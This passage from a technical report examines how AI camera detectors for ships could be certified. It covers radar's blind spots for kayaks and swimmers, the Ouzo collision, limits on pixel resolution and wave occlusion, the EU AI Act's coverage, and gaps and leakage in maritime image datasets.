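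That observation exposes a weakness in the existing standard. A camera can meet the range requirement because the buoy is visible in the picture, even if an officer who glances at the screen every few minutes would miss it. Software that marks possible objects could prevent such misses, and BSH concludes that it benefits crews on commercial ships, especially at night, when constant watching is tiring. BSH bases this conclusion on screen images and observations on board, which make the benefit plausible but do not provide a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

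The trials also showed that waves, rain and spray hid or weakened the small light on a man-overboard marker, so that it might be visible for only a split second. A steady target would not reveal this problem. BSH expects the same difficulty with a half-submerged container or a whale. Tracking software that waits for several matching detections before reporting an object may discard such brief sightings as noise.

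### What the procedure lacks for a learned detector

Type approval needs a performance standard to test against, and none has been agreed for learned detection. BSH leaves the acceptable values of mean average precision (mAP) and intersection over union (IoU) to later discussion at IMO. Five common detector designs in its report have mAP values between 36.4 and 51.4 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A laboratory could repeat these measurements precisely, but without agreed acceptable values it could not decide which of the five should pass. *Leveraging Maritime Automation for Port Maintenance* (2025) notes that autonomous ships as a whole also still need a certification process and test methods.

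Even with an agreed pass mark, the target list for a learned detector could not be as short as the radar list, because a detector has no equivalent of radar cross-section. Size and contrast matter, but two boats of equal size and contrast can get very different scores if one resembles the boats in the training images and the other is a type the detector has never processed. The sea, sky and shore behind the boat also affect the score. An engineer therefore can't use results from two objects to infer how the detector will perform on a third of intermediate size.

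*BAnA Studie zur Bewertung von Algorithmen für nautische Anwendungen* (Koch, Stach and colleagues, 2024), the German study behind BSH's survey, instead says that image data should cover a wide range of the scenes and conditions the system is likely to meet in use. The study used three public collections, from Singapore, Finland and Slovenia, and an internal one from the port of Hamburg. Together these provide little information about ice off Greenland or fishing fleets off West Africa.

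Hardware tests leave most of a detector's behaviour untested. Suppose a laboratory puts a camera with a built-in detector on a vibration table and checks its performance by pointing it at a picture of a ship. A correct box around the ship confirms that the camera, processor and software still work together. The same system might miss a grey inflatable against grey water on every voyage, and the vibration test would not reveal this because nothing is broken. The environmental tests remain necessary, because a loose lens or an overheated processor can ruin a good detector.

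Retraining is the hardest part to fit into type approval. Suppose a detector finds the kayak in 90 of 100 recorded encounters, and in 93 after retraining. The new version may have found the kayak in eight encounters where the old one missed it, but missed it in five that the old one handled correctly. If those five all involve low sun, the update has made the ship less safe in the evening even though the total improved. Retraining can shift every weight slightly, and an engineer cannot tell from the weights which kinds of scene to test again.

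The certificate's wording gives limited guidance on retraining. Retraining changes no component or material, and the program code around the network may stay the same, yet the product detects different objects afterwards. If DNV treated every retraining as a significant design change, the maker would have to produce much of the evidence again each time and might put off correcting a known fault. If DNV treated it as a minor release, ships could carry a detector whose current version nobody had tested.

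When DNV (2023) announced its guidance on AI, it warned that each new data point could invalidate a conventional certificate, which normally lasts three to five years. This would be true of a system that keeps learning in service. Most ship detectors have frozen weights, so for them the problem arises with each new release. DNV's answer is to repeat the assurance at least as often as the system changes.

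Even a frozen detector can become less suitable over time. A new kind of craft may become popular, or the shipowner may move the vessel to waters with different boats. The radar standard's comparison with a calibrated level would not detect this, because the camera and software would still perform as they did at installation.

### Could the floating-target trial simply be extended?

One option is to keep ISO 16273 and add detection to it. BSH recommends that the responsible experts review whether the standard should include daylight cameras and AI-based detection as options, partly to prevent different groups from writing parallel standards. The standard is currently under review, but the review may leave it unchanged.

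The proposal has advantages. The target, the distance and the required probability already exist, and BSH has shown that a crew can take an AI system to sea and run the trial. The tester would only have to check whether the system reported the target, instead of whether an observer could see it. A product that did not report a metal object at 600 metres on a clear night would fail, regardless of the manufacturer's claims. Buyers would also get at least one result they could compare across products.

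Passing would prove much less for a detector than it does for a camera, though. The metal target can represent a log or a whale only because a person interprets the picture. When software interprets it, detecting the target is evidence only about that target and whatever the detector treats similarly, and nobody knows in advance what that includes. A maker could also add a few thousand photographs of the published target to the training data. This might be done in good faith, but the detector would pass without getting any better at finding logs.

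Adding more targets helps, but the number of tests grows quickly. Testing the eight kinds of hazard that the metal target represents by day, at dusk and at night, in three sea states, and in clear air, haze and rain would take 8 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 runs, even with only one specimen of each hazard and one run per combination. A later section works out how many runs it takes to support a given miss rate. Some hazards, such as whales and drifting ice, are also hard to arrange for a test.

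The trial would also need a false alarm limit. The night vision standard has none, because equipment that only shows a picture raises no alarms about objects. Without a limit, a detector that marked every wave would pass. Copying the radar figure of 1 in 10,000 would not solve this, because its effect depends on how often the system makes a decision. A camera system with that probability of a false report in each frame would produce nine false reports an hour at 25 frames a second.

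BSH also proposes that approving authorities keep a collection of images that makers never receive, and that everyone use a common minimum set of object classes, such as "buoy", "sail boat", "vessel" and "obstacle". A hidden collection makes it harder to train for the test, and it can contain thousands of scenes that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage at sea. But each image is recorded with a particular camera. If the product under test uses a different lens, resolution or thermal sensor, the result only shows how its software performs on another system's images. A class such as "obstacle" also doesn't specify which obstacles the collection must contain.

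So the extended trial makes sense as a minimum requirement. Together with a hidden image collection, it would exclude poor products and uncover some weaknesses in better ones. It would not be enough for approval on its own, as the radar tests are, because too much would depend on objects and conditions outside the test. BSH describes object classification as not yet reliable and presents the system's output as possible indications for the crew, which is a much weaker claim than that the system can replace a lookout.

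### How EU law divides the matter

Two EU laws could apply to a learned detector on a ship. The Marine Equipment Directive (2014/90/EU) makes type approval part of EU law. It covers equipment on EU-flagged ships that international conventions require the Administration to approve. An independent body must assess each product. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, the quality of training and test data, accuracy and human oversight.

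Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and requires third-party assessment. Section B of that annex includes the Marine Equipment Directive. For the laws in Section B, the AI Act leaves most of the regulation to the sector concerned.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps this division. For high-risk systems in Section B products, the only parts of the Act that apply in full are Article 6(1) on classification, the new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes) apply only to the extent that the sector's own law has incorporated the AI requirements.

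One of the articles between 102 and 112 of the AI Act adds a paragraph to the Marine Equipment Directive. It requires the European Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems that are safety components when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. The maker of a marine detector therefore has no direct duty under the Act to meet those requirements, which become binding only when the Commission puts them into a marine specification or standard.

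An electronic lookout is fairly clearly a safety component. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes user assistance only where that assistance has nothing to do with safety, and even then it covers a system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A product is therefore not excluded merely because it assists the officer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the amendment, support the same conclusion. They count detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as a safety function, and missed detections (false negatives) as failures.

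The condition that the directive must cover the product is harder to meet. SOLAS does not require ships to carry a camera-based detector, so the directive probably does not cover one sold as a separate device. The European Commission also states that Article 6(1) does not extend existing product laws to new products. The outcome may therefore depend on how the maker sells the software. A detector built into approved night vision equipment for a fast ferry would probably be a high-risk system, but the same detector sold as a separate advisory display for a container ship would probably fall outside this route, even though a miss could be just as dangerous.

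Under the amendment, the high-risk rules apply to systems classified under Article 6(1) from 2 August 2028. The amendment also moves machinery into Section B and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law that apply by the same date. The paragraph added to the Marine Equipment Directive sets no deadline for equivalent marine requirements.

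## Detecting small craft, people in the water and floating debris

A type-approved radar can miss a kayak, a swimmer or a drifting container, and AIS and charts rarely show them either. That leaves the lookout and the camera, but these objects are also the hardest to detect optically because they are small or sit low in the water.

### Why radar loses small objects

A radar echo depends on an object's material and shape as well as its size. Steel reflects strongly, but fibreglass lets much of the pulse through, so a fibreglass yacht's echo comes largely from its engine, mast and metal fittings. A swimmer's echo is weak because only the head and shoulders are above water. Sea clutter, the echoes from waves, can hide these weak echoes and is strongest close to the ship. Radars have a control that suppresses clutter, but it can also suppress a small boat's echo.

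Luke (2007), in *Performance investigation of marine radar reflectors on the market*, modelled the radar detection of small craft for the British defence research company QinetiQ. The model has an X-band radar 30 metres above the sea, a target 4 metres above the water, a 16-knot wind and a swell of about 1.5 metres. A target counts as detected if it appears in the same place in at least 5 of 10 scans. A target with a radar cross-section of 1 square metre has at least a 50% chance of detection only at ranges of 2.6 to 3.1 and 4.6 to 9.1 nautical miles. An officer might therefore see a yacht on the radar at six miles and lose it as it comes closer. A ship at 19 knots covers the last 2.6 miles in about eight minutes. A cross-section of 2 square metres or more makes detection inside 2 miles much more likely. Luke warns that the figures hold only for this antenna height, target height and sea.

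Yachts carry radar reflectors to strengthen their echo, but many reflectors work badly when the boat tilts. Luke measured nine reflectors in a laboratory. One popular type, made of three metal plates slotted together at right angles, had a peak radar cross-section of 67 square metres when upright, with deep gaps between the peaks. On a measure that accounts for these gaps, it scored 1.3 square metres upright and 0.3 when tilted by 15 degrees. A tube-shaped reflector averaged 2.6 square metres upright and 0.15 when tilted by 5 degrees. According to Practical Boat Owner's *MAIB / Qinetiq results available to download*, none of the nine met a draft standard that required 7.5 square metres at tilts of up to 20 degrees. British official guidance, *MGN 349*, advises skippers that ships' radars may not readily show a small craft, whatever reflector it carries.

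Kayaks sit even lower in the water. *Radar, Reflectors and Sea Kayaks* (Springuel, MacDonald and Travis, 2005) describes three trials on the coast of Maine in 2003 and 2004, each with a different radar-equipped vessel. Observers graded the kayak's echo on up to 100 sweeps per run. Kayaks showed up consistently at an eighth and a quarter of a nautical mile (about 230 and 460 metres). A motorboat at 15 knots covers the longer of those distances in one minute. At one mile, kayaks rarely appeared, with or without a reflector, according to the University of Maine's *Sea Kayak Visibility Studied*. The reflector that worked best was a homemade foil hat, probably because it sat higher than anything fixed to the deck. Springuel and colleagues also found that waves mattered less when the radar antenna was higher, so a large ship's radar may detect kayaks better than the radars in these trials did.

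Radar has difficulty detecting a person in the water because their echo is almost the same as a wave's, according to *Reliably Locating Shipwreck Survivors* from Fraunhofer FHR, a German radar research institute. Its developers address this with a lifejacket transponder that answers at a different frequency. In a Baltic Sea test, their radar located a dummy at up to 600 metres with a battery-free transponder and at 6 kilometres with a powered one. This method doesn't help detect swimmers or kayakers who have no transponder.

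Navtech Radar's *Object detection from a small Vessel* reports that the company's radar, mounted on a 6.2-metre boat, could resolve a swimmer, a kayaker and a paddleboarder at up to 250 metres. In another trial, the company reports distinguishing a dummy from the surrounding noise at up to 90 metres. These are the manufacturer's own demonstrations, and maximum detection distances don't indicate how often the radar misses a target. Even if the 250-metre figure is accurate, a ship travelling at 10 knots would cover that distance in only 49 seconds.

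### The loss of the Ouzo

On the night of 20 to 21 August 2006, the 7.75-metre yacht *Ouzo* was sailing south of the Isle of Wight with three men on board. The 177-metre ferry *Pride of Bilbao* was coming up behind her at 19 knots. All three men died, and searchers never found the yacht. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) traced the encounter from the ferry's voyage recorder. Its *Report on the investigation of the loss of the sailing yacht Ouzo* (2007) concludes that the ferry either hit *Ouzo* or passed so close that her wash swamped or capsized the yacht.

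| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:57 | A new lookout arrives on the bridge from the brightly lit decks |
| 01:01 | The ferry starts a slow turn; on her old course she would have passed the yacht at about half a nautical mile |
| 01:04 | The officer checks the radar, finds nothing close and returns to the chartroom; the yacht is about a mile ahead |
| 01:07:25 | The lookout notices a dim white light, about 300 metres away |
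| 01:07:52 | The yacht passes down the ferry's side |

In the 27 seconds between sighting and passing, the officer tried to turn away using the autopilot, but the ferry's heading changed by only 1 degree. The MAIB thinks it was probably too late for any manoeuvre to work.

The night was dark but clear, and the regulations require a yacht of this size to show sidelights visible at 1 mile and a stern light visible at 2 miles. The lookout was experienced and watching conscientiously, but his light-sensitive glasses blocked at least 20% of the light. He had been on the bridge for only nine minutes, so his eyes were still adapting to the dark, and white light was leaking from the chartroom behind him. MAIB could not establish the state of the yacht's lights. The plastic lens may have been crazed with age, the bulb may have been too weak or have failed, and a heeling yacht's lights look dimmer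 from the side.

Both of the ferry's radars were working correctly, but investigators found no trace of *Ouzo* in the recorded X-band picture, even though they knew where to look. The yacht's port quarter (the left side of the stern) faced the ferry, which gave a very small radar cross-section. The sea was moderate, and the officer had left the clutter control on automatic. A shore radar had probably tracked *Ouzo* in sheltered water earlier that evening. When MAIB repeated the trip with a nearly identical yacht without a reflector, the shore radar detected it easily. *Ouzo*'s crew usually hoisted a reflector at night, but even with it, the ferry's radar would have had at best a 50% chance of detecting the yacht at close range.

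AIS would not have helped either, because the ferry's radar did not display AIS data. The encounter was one of many. MAIB's database held 87 hazardous incidents and 14 collisions between yachts and merchant ships in open sea over ten years. One of the near misses, in 2000, involved the same ferry, whose crew later said they had "lost" the yacht on radar. MAIB's *Flyer to the Merchant Shipping Industry* advises officers to switch regularly to manual clutter control to check for small targets.

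An electronic lookout might have changed the outcome. A camera does not need time to adapt to the dark, and it keeps recording while the officer is in the chartroom. If it had detected the yacht at 600 metres, the distance in the night vision standard, the officer would have had about 61 seconds instead of 27. But a daylight camera would have depended on the same dim lights as the human lookout. A thermal camera would not have needed the lights, but it would have had to pick out a small hull and sails that may have been close to the temperature of their surroundings.

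### Pixels on target

How much a camera records of a distant object follows from its geometry:

pixels on target = object size / (range × angle covered by one pixel, in radians)

In a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers 0.031 degrees, or 0.000545 radians. At 500 metres that is a patch 0.27 metres wide, so a swimmer's head 0.3 metres across spans about 1.1 pixels. A ship heading straight for the swimmer at 10 knots would cover that distance in 97 seconds.

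One pixel has a brightness and a colour but no shape. The signal is often weaker still, because the head rarely lines up with a single pixel, and if it straddles two, each mixes head and water. The head does not become 10 pixels wide, enough for a rough outline, until the ship is 55 metres, or 11 seconds, away.

The detector may then discard part of what the camera recorded. Many networks shrink the image before they process it. By default, YOLOv5, the detector in the Harmaja trials, reduces the longer side to 640 pixels, which would leave the head about a third of a pixel wide. The network then downsamples the image further in several steps, so its later layers describe blocks of pixels. Liu and colleagues explain that this can weaken or remove small objects. The earlier layers keep fine detail, but ripples, highlights and rain easily disturb them.

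Cutting the full-size image into tiles and running the detector on each avoids the first reduction, which preserves the 1.1 pixels but does not add any. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) does this for drone images and adapts the tiles to the drone's altitude. A 1,920 by 1,080 image needs six tiles of 640 by 640 pixels, so detection takes about six times as much computing.

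### What a narrower lens gains and loses

A narrower lens spreads the same number of pixels over a smaller angle. The table compares the 60-degree camera with two narrower ones, all with images 1,920 pixels wide. The 27-degree view provides the 70 pixels per degree specified in the Finnish requirements for an electronic lookout, and the 2.3-degree view represents a strong zoom.

| Field of view | Head at 500 m | Range at which the head is 10 pixels wide | Width of sea covered at 500 m | Views needed for 120 degrees |
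|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.1 pixels | 55 m | 577 m | 2 |
| 27° | 2.4 pixels | 120 m | 244 m | 5 |
| 2.3° | 29 pixels | 1,430 m | 20 m | 53 |

The zoom extends the range by a factor of 26, but at 500 metres it covers a strip of sea no more than about 24 metres wide. At two seconds per view, a sweep of all 53 views would take 106 seconds, and the ship in the example would reach the swimmer before the sweep was complete.

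The 2.3-degree lens belongs to the zoom camera mentioned earlier, which detected a boat at 6.8 kilometres against a calculated 5.8 for a human lookout. Maritime Reporter (2021) describes the test, which the manufacturer ran in the Helsinki archipelago in clear weather and light wind, with the camera 10 metres above the water. For a 7-metre boat, the article calculates a range of 5.7 kilometres for the camera and 2.6 for a human lookout, so the 5.8 figure is close to the camera's calculated range, not the lookout's. The vessel carrying the camera was stationary. With a view only 1.3 degrees high, one degree of pitch would move the boat across most of the image. The testers knew where the boats were, so the trial shows how far away the camera can detect a boat but not whether the system would have found the boats without that knowledge.

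Human eyes involve the same compromise. For a boat 4.7 metres long and 1 metre high, Maritime Reporter calculates that a lookout can detect it at 1.7 kilometres when looking almost straight at it, but at only 0.1 kilometres when looking 30 degrees to one side. People compensate by looking towards anything that catches their attention. A ship can similarly use radar or a wide camera to point the zoom camera. This works for a yacht with a weak but visible radar echo, but a swimmer who gives no usable echo and fills one pixel of the wide image may never trigger the zoom.

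### Behind the waves

All these figures assume that the object is in view, but low objects spend part of the time behind waves. Suppose that a swimmer is in a trough and the next crest towards the ship is 30 metres away and 1.5 metres higher. The camera's line of sight slopes down towards the swimmer, so it passes over part of the crest's height. The crest hides everything below roughly

1.5 − (camera height × 30 / range) metres

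| Range | Hidden height, camera at 20 m | Hidden height, camera at 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.9 m | 1.4 m |
| 500 m | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 400 m | none | 1.3 m |
| 60 m | none | none |

From a ship's bridge, this crest barely hides the swimmer's head at 500 metres. Beyond 600 metres it hides a container floating with half a metre above the water, and beyond about 460 metres it hides a log with 0.2 metres above the water. All three reappear when a wave lifts them. A whale also disappears when it dives. From a small autonomous boat with its camera 3 metres up, the swimmer drops out of view in every trough until the boat is very close. Real waves are irregular, so the actual gaps in visibility vary. When an object is partly hidden, the software treats its lowest visible point as the waterline and places the object too far away.

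Averaging 25 successive frames reduces random noise by a factor of five, but only if the object stays on the same pixels. A person's head that is one pixel wide in the image moves off its pixel when image stabilisation is off by 0.03 degrees or when the next wave lifts the person.

The second way is to wait for the object to reappear. Let a wave pass every six seconds and give the detector one good look at the swimmer each time, with a 50% chance of detection. Let a glint or a breaking crest produce a false detection at the same spot with a 5% chance per wave. Over six waves, or 36 seconds, two rules for reporting give these results:

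| Rule | Chance of reporting the swimmer | Chance of a false report at that spot |
|---|---|---|
| Report after one detection | 98% | 26% |
| Report after three detections | 66% | 0.2% |

The first rule would give the crew too many false alarms, because the camera covers thousands of such spots. The second rule is slower, since the third detection comes on average at the sixth wave, when a ship at 10 knots has already covered about 185 of the 500 metres. The second rule also assumes that false detections are independent, which is not true in sun glitter because the same patch keeps producing them.

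The man-overboard lights in BSH's sea trials are an extreme case, as they were at times visible for only a split second. BSH concludes that the detector must use little computing power and respond with little delay. If a light shows for 0.2 seconds, a detector that processes two frames a second has a 40% chance of capturing it in a frame, while one that processes 25 captures it in about five. The larger networks and extra tiles that help with tiny objects slow the detector down, which makes brief lights easier to miss.

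### What recent tests measured from the water

The *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* reports how competing detectors scored on images with hidden labels. In its thermal competition, which used images from German, British and Dutch waters, 63.4% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Navigational objects had a median size of about 8 by 19 pixels, and every method did worse on them than on vessels.

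The winning entry reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 49%, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It scored 83% at a threshold of 0.5 and 47% at 0.75. Part of this drop comes from slightly misplaced boxes, which reduce IoU most for small objects, rather than from missed objects.

The winning score is less relevant to a ship for two reasons. The team combined six models that together took about 100 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, longer than the 97 seconds to contact in the swimmer example. The team also trained on the unlabelled test images, and a product at sea cannot be trained in advance on the images it will have to process. The organisers' simple detector ran at about 32 images a second and reached 31%.

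A second competition used LaRS, a dataset of images from small surface vessels, with labels that include swimmers, rowing boats, paddle boards and animals. The measure was panoptic quality, which combines how many objects a method finds with how well its masks fit them. The best entry scored 96% on water, sky and fixed obstacles but 38% on the eight kinds of moving obstacle. A specialised marine method outside the competition reached 43%. The smallest objects were the most numerous and had the lowest detection rates. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* breaks these results down by object size and by conditions such as rain, fog and reflections, but not by distance or wave height, so a shipowner can't use them to work out how far away a swimmer will be when the system first reports one.

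### Why drone results do not transfer

Much of the research on detecting people in the water uses drones. The public SeaDronesSee collection has about 14,000 images in its detection set, with labels for swimmers with and without life jackets. According to *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, about 500 of these images come from a multispectral camera at altitudes between 20 and 259 metres, mostly above 200. *MITE-Net* (2026) builds a harder test from the same collection, in which most objects cover no more than 256 pixels and many no more than 64, the area of an 8 by 8 square.

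Drone researchers consider these objects tiny, but a head seen by the ship's 60-degree camera is 8 pixels wide only within about 70 metres. The viewing angle differs even more. A drone looking steeply down can record a swimmer's whole body against water, and waves hardly ever block its view. A camera 20 metres up on a ship views a swimmer 500 metres away from only 2.3 degrees above the horizontal, so it records a head among wave crests, often with the horizon or shore just above. A detector's good score on drone images is therefore weak evidence of how well it will perform from a ship's bridge.

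Some sensor research for drones could also apply to ships. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) examines event cameras, in which each pixel records changes in brightness separately instead of contributing to a full frame at fixed intervals. This reduces motion blur and handles large differences in brightness, both of which are also problems on ships. The study uses existing drone footage with artificial blur, so it does not show how an event camera would respond to a sea surface whose brightness constantly changes.

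In December 2024, BSH and the German sea rescue service DGzRS agreed on tests at sea with real swimmers. Night vision devices already detect larger objects well, according to marineforum's *Hamburg*, but a head often takes up only a few pixels, and the systems cannot always distinguish it from interference. The partners plan to try more powerful sensors and more precise processing, and to increase the range of the lights on life-saving equipment. They hope that merchant ships will later use such systems to report tree trunks, containers and life rafts. There is little to build on for tree trunks and containers, because the two MaCVi competitions and SeaDronesSee have no class for them. A later section covers how a detector might report an object outside its trained classes.

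## What training and test images cover and what they leave out

A detector trained without images of drifting containers cannot learn what they look like, and a test without such images will not reveal the gap. The same applies to conditions such as darkness and rain. The operational design domain (ODD) is the maker's list of conditions in which the system should work safely. Coverage is how well the training images and the test images each match that list.

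### A grid of 2,304 combinations

Suppose the ODD of an electronic lookout includes six sea states, four lighting conditions, four types of weather, eight types of target and three distance bands. That makes 6 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 2,304 combinations, or cells. The shares of sightings below are invented but plausible for a merchant ship near a coast. A sighting is one object in one distance band during one encounter.

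| Dimension | Assumed share of sightings |
|---|---|
| Sea state | 1: 15%; 2: 30%; 3: 30%; 4: 17%; 5: 6%; 6: 2% |
| Lighting | Day 55%; night 30%; dusk or dawn 8%; low sun 7% |
| Weather | Clear or cloudy 85%; rain 9%; fog 5%; snow 1% |
| Target | Merchant ship 50%; fishing vessel 20%; yacht or motorboat 20%; buoy 9%; kayak 0.7%; swimmer 0.1%; container or log 0.1%; whale 0.1% |
| Distance | Over 2 km: 60%; 500 m to 2 km: 30%; under 500 m: 10% |

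If the dimensions are independent, multiplying the shares gives the expected share of sightings in each cell. A merchant ship over 2 kilometres away, on a clear day in sea state 2, accounts for 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 4.2% of sightings, or about 420 in a collection of 10,000. A swimmer within 500 metres, on a rainy night in sea state 4, accounts for one in 2.2 million.

At least 1,241 cells, or 54% of the grid, have no sightings. Kayaks, swimmers, containers or logs, and whales take up half the grid, or 1,152 cells, but account for only 100 of the 10,000 sightings. Even if each of those sightings fell in a different cell, 1,052 cells would be empty. The other four targets in snow take up another 288 cells but account for only 99 sightings, so at least 189 of those cells are empty too.

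Real conditions are correlated. Kayakers prefer calm summer days, so sightings of them are concentrated in a few cells. A combination whose cell is empty may still be important, because a sailor can fall overboard in weather in which nobody would swim.

A maker can shrink the grid by narrowing the ODD. Excluding snow and sea states 4 to 6 leaves 864 cells. Jokela and Kauvo narrowed theirs by limiting their electronic lookout to light winds and light levels of at least 400 lux. The ship still meets small boats at night, when a person has to find them.

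There is some evidence that misses are concentrated among the obstacle types and conditions that few images cover. In one contest reported in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, the runner-up team examined the obstacles an earlier version of its network had missed and found that most were small or rare types in unusual light.

### What the public datasets contain

According to BSH's *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, nobody in 2023 had published a sufficiently comprehensive set of labelled images of buoys, obstacles or navigation aids. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger dataset, but it covers only ships. Its 100,576 images come from the waters around Zhoushan, China, and most were recorded from a port supply vessel over three months.

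Other datasets are smaller but more varied. *MULTIAQUA* (Muhovič and Perš, 2025) combines several types of sensor. For MODS, described in *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022), an expert steered a small boat straight at obstacles or close past them. The table draws on these sources and on *LaRS*, which compares older datasets with its own.

| Dataset | Place and viewpoint | Size or contents | Labels | Weather and light | Rare targets |
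|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Maritime Dataset (2017) | Singapore; shore and ship | 16,000 to 20,000 frames, depending on the count | Boxes, 10 classes | No labels for conditions | Few small objects: 10% are under 32 × 32 pixels |
| MODS (2021) | One location at sea; small boat | 8,175 frames | Boxes for 3 classes, plus the water's edge | No labels for conditions | Deliberate close approaches |
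| LaRS (2023) | Lakes, rivers and seas worldwide; mostly small boats | 4,006 frames, each with the 9 before it | Masks for 8 moving and 3 background classes | 19 scene labels, including night, rain and fog | Swimmers, animals, paddle boards, rowing boats |
| Maritime Collision Avoidance Dataset (2023–25) | German, British and Dutch waters | 1,258 thermal images | Boxes for vessels and navigational objects | Thermal, for night and poor visibility | No class of their own |
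| MULTIAQUA (2025) | Small uncrewed boat | Matched colour, thermal, infrared and lidar data | Masks for water, sky, fixed and moving obstacles | Day for training, night for the hard test | No class of their own |
| WUTDet (2026) | Zhoushan; 35-metre supply vessel | 100,576 images | Boxes for ships only | Fog, glare, low light, rain, normal | None |

LaRS is the only one of the six datasets that labels both the weather and several rare obstacles, but its 4,006 frames average fewer than two for each of the 2,304 cells. MassMIND, a thermal dataset, has a class for living obstacles, according to *Event Detection in Videos* (2026).

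The number of frames also overstates the variety of situations in a dataset. *MVTD* (2025) offers about 150,000 frames for testing tracking software, but they come from 182 video sequences, an average of about 820 frames each. A sequence corresponds more closely to an encounter than a frame does, so 182 is a better estimate of how many different situations the dataset covers.

Even a collection drawn from varied sources can be lopsided. *Neptune-X* (2025) describes 11,900 images for training an image generator (a later section covers generated images). About 55% show sunny weather, 4% rain and 2.5% night, and only 21% show the view from a ship. Floating objects make up 1.5% of the labelled objects. Each image has one label for both weather and light, so a user cannot look up how many images show rain at night.

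Researchers also remove images that a test would need. Liang and colleagues discarded video without ships and frames with severe blur. This saves labelling work, but a test on the remaining images cannot measure how many false alarms per hour a detector produces over empty water. The test also leaves out the blurred frames that a camera on a pitching ship will record.

Sjöblom, Benderius and colleagues (2023), in *Reeds*, consider most published maritime datasets unfit for developing and certifying automatic navigation because of weak sensors, inaccurate time stamps and data unsuited to maritime use. Their Swedish dataset synchronises cameras, radar and lidar to within microseconds, but according to *LaRS* it was released without obstacle labels, so it could not be used on its own to test whether a detector finds boats.

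### How far scores fall on unfamiliar images

MaCVi's contest on MULTIAQUA tests how networks perform when the training data lacks one lighting condition. The teams received daytime recordings, and the organisers also scored their networks on withheld night recordings. The table shows the IoU for moving obstacles, which here measures the overlap between the pixels the network marked as obstacles and the correct ones.

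| Entry | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' reference | 70% | 37% |
| First place | 79% | 35% |
| Second place | 70% | 7% |
| Third place | 61% | 14% |

All these networks could also use thermal and lidar data, so adding sensors that work in the dark did not solve the problem. The winning team nearly doubled its night score, averaged over all classes, by artificially darkening its training images. Part of the fall in scores from day to night may have occurred because the teams had the labels for the daytime test and could tune their networks to it.

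A change of place can do as much damage as a change of light. The difference in a detector's performance between two sources of images is called the domain gap. *LaRS* measures it by training the same segmentation network, KNet, on different datasets and testing it on the LaRS test images:

| Training data | Labelled images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaSTr1325 | 1,325 | 28% | 70% | 40% |
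| MaSTr1478 | 1,478 | 52% | 67% | 59% |
| MaSTr1478 and ROSEBUD | 2,027 | 55% | 68% | 61% |
| LaRS | about 2,600 | 68% | 80% | 73% |

*A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles* reports that researchers recorded the MaSTr1325 images from a small boat in one coastal area over 24 months. Training on MaSTr1325 instead of LaRS lowers F1 by 33 points, mainly because of false alarms. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are. The true drop in F1 is probably larger, because a third of LaRS consists of images from MaSTr1325, so some of the test images may have been in the training data.

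MaSTr1478 adds 153 images of inland waters, many with strong reflections, to MaSTr1325. These images raised precision from 28% to 52%, which accounts for more than half of those 33 points. Adding the 549 river images of ROSEBUD then brought only 3 more points.

Liang and colleagues ran a similar test with box detectors. Their best detector, trained on WUTDet, reached an mAP of 71.8% on WUTDet's test images. Its mAP fell to 46.3% on Ship-GEN, which mixes test images from WUTDet and two other datasets. Because some of the Ship-GEN images come from WUTDet, this 25.5-point drop understates how much worse the detector does on the other two datasets.

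The detector trained on WUTDet still did better than the same detector trained on either of the other two datasets, which scored 31.9% and 25.4%. It did better on small and medium-sized ships, but training on WSODD, which has less than a tenth as many images, gave a slightly higher score on large ships. The detector trained on WSODD may have been helped by familiar test images, because Ship-GEN contains WSODD's entire test set.

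### Neighbouring frames in training and test sets

Frames recorded a few seconds apart show nearly the same picture, because a ship at 10 knots moves only 26 metres in five seconds. If a researcher keeps one frame every five seconds and randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to validation and testing, a test frame has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. Engineers call this overlap leakage, and it means a detector can score well by memorising a particular ship against a particular shore.

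WUTDet may have this problem. Liang and colleagues kept one frame every 1 to 5 seconds, removed very similar ones, and split the rest 8:1:1 while balancing object sizes and scenes. They do not describe keeping all frames from one voyage in the same split. Some of the fall from 71.8% to 46.3% may therefore come from an inflated first score rather than harder images in the second test.

Research on recognising ships by their underwater sound suggests how leakage affects results. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) compares a split by date with a random one. In the random split, no recording was in both the training and test sets, but the same ships and seasons were. This split raised the accuracy of the ResNet18 network but worsened its results on two other collections. *UniqueShip* (2026) therefore proposes that publishers supply fixed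 splits that prevent leakage.

For camera images, the basic remedy is to put each voyage entirely in either training or testing. *LaRS* comes close by keeping all frames from a video sequence in the same set. *SeaDronesSee* (2021) cuts each drone video into three blocks, one each for training, validation and testing. This keeps most neighbouring frames in the same block, but the same swimmers in the same light can still appear in all three.

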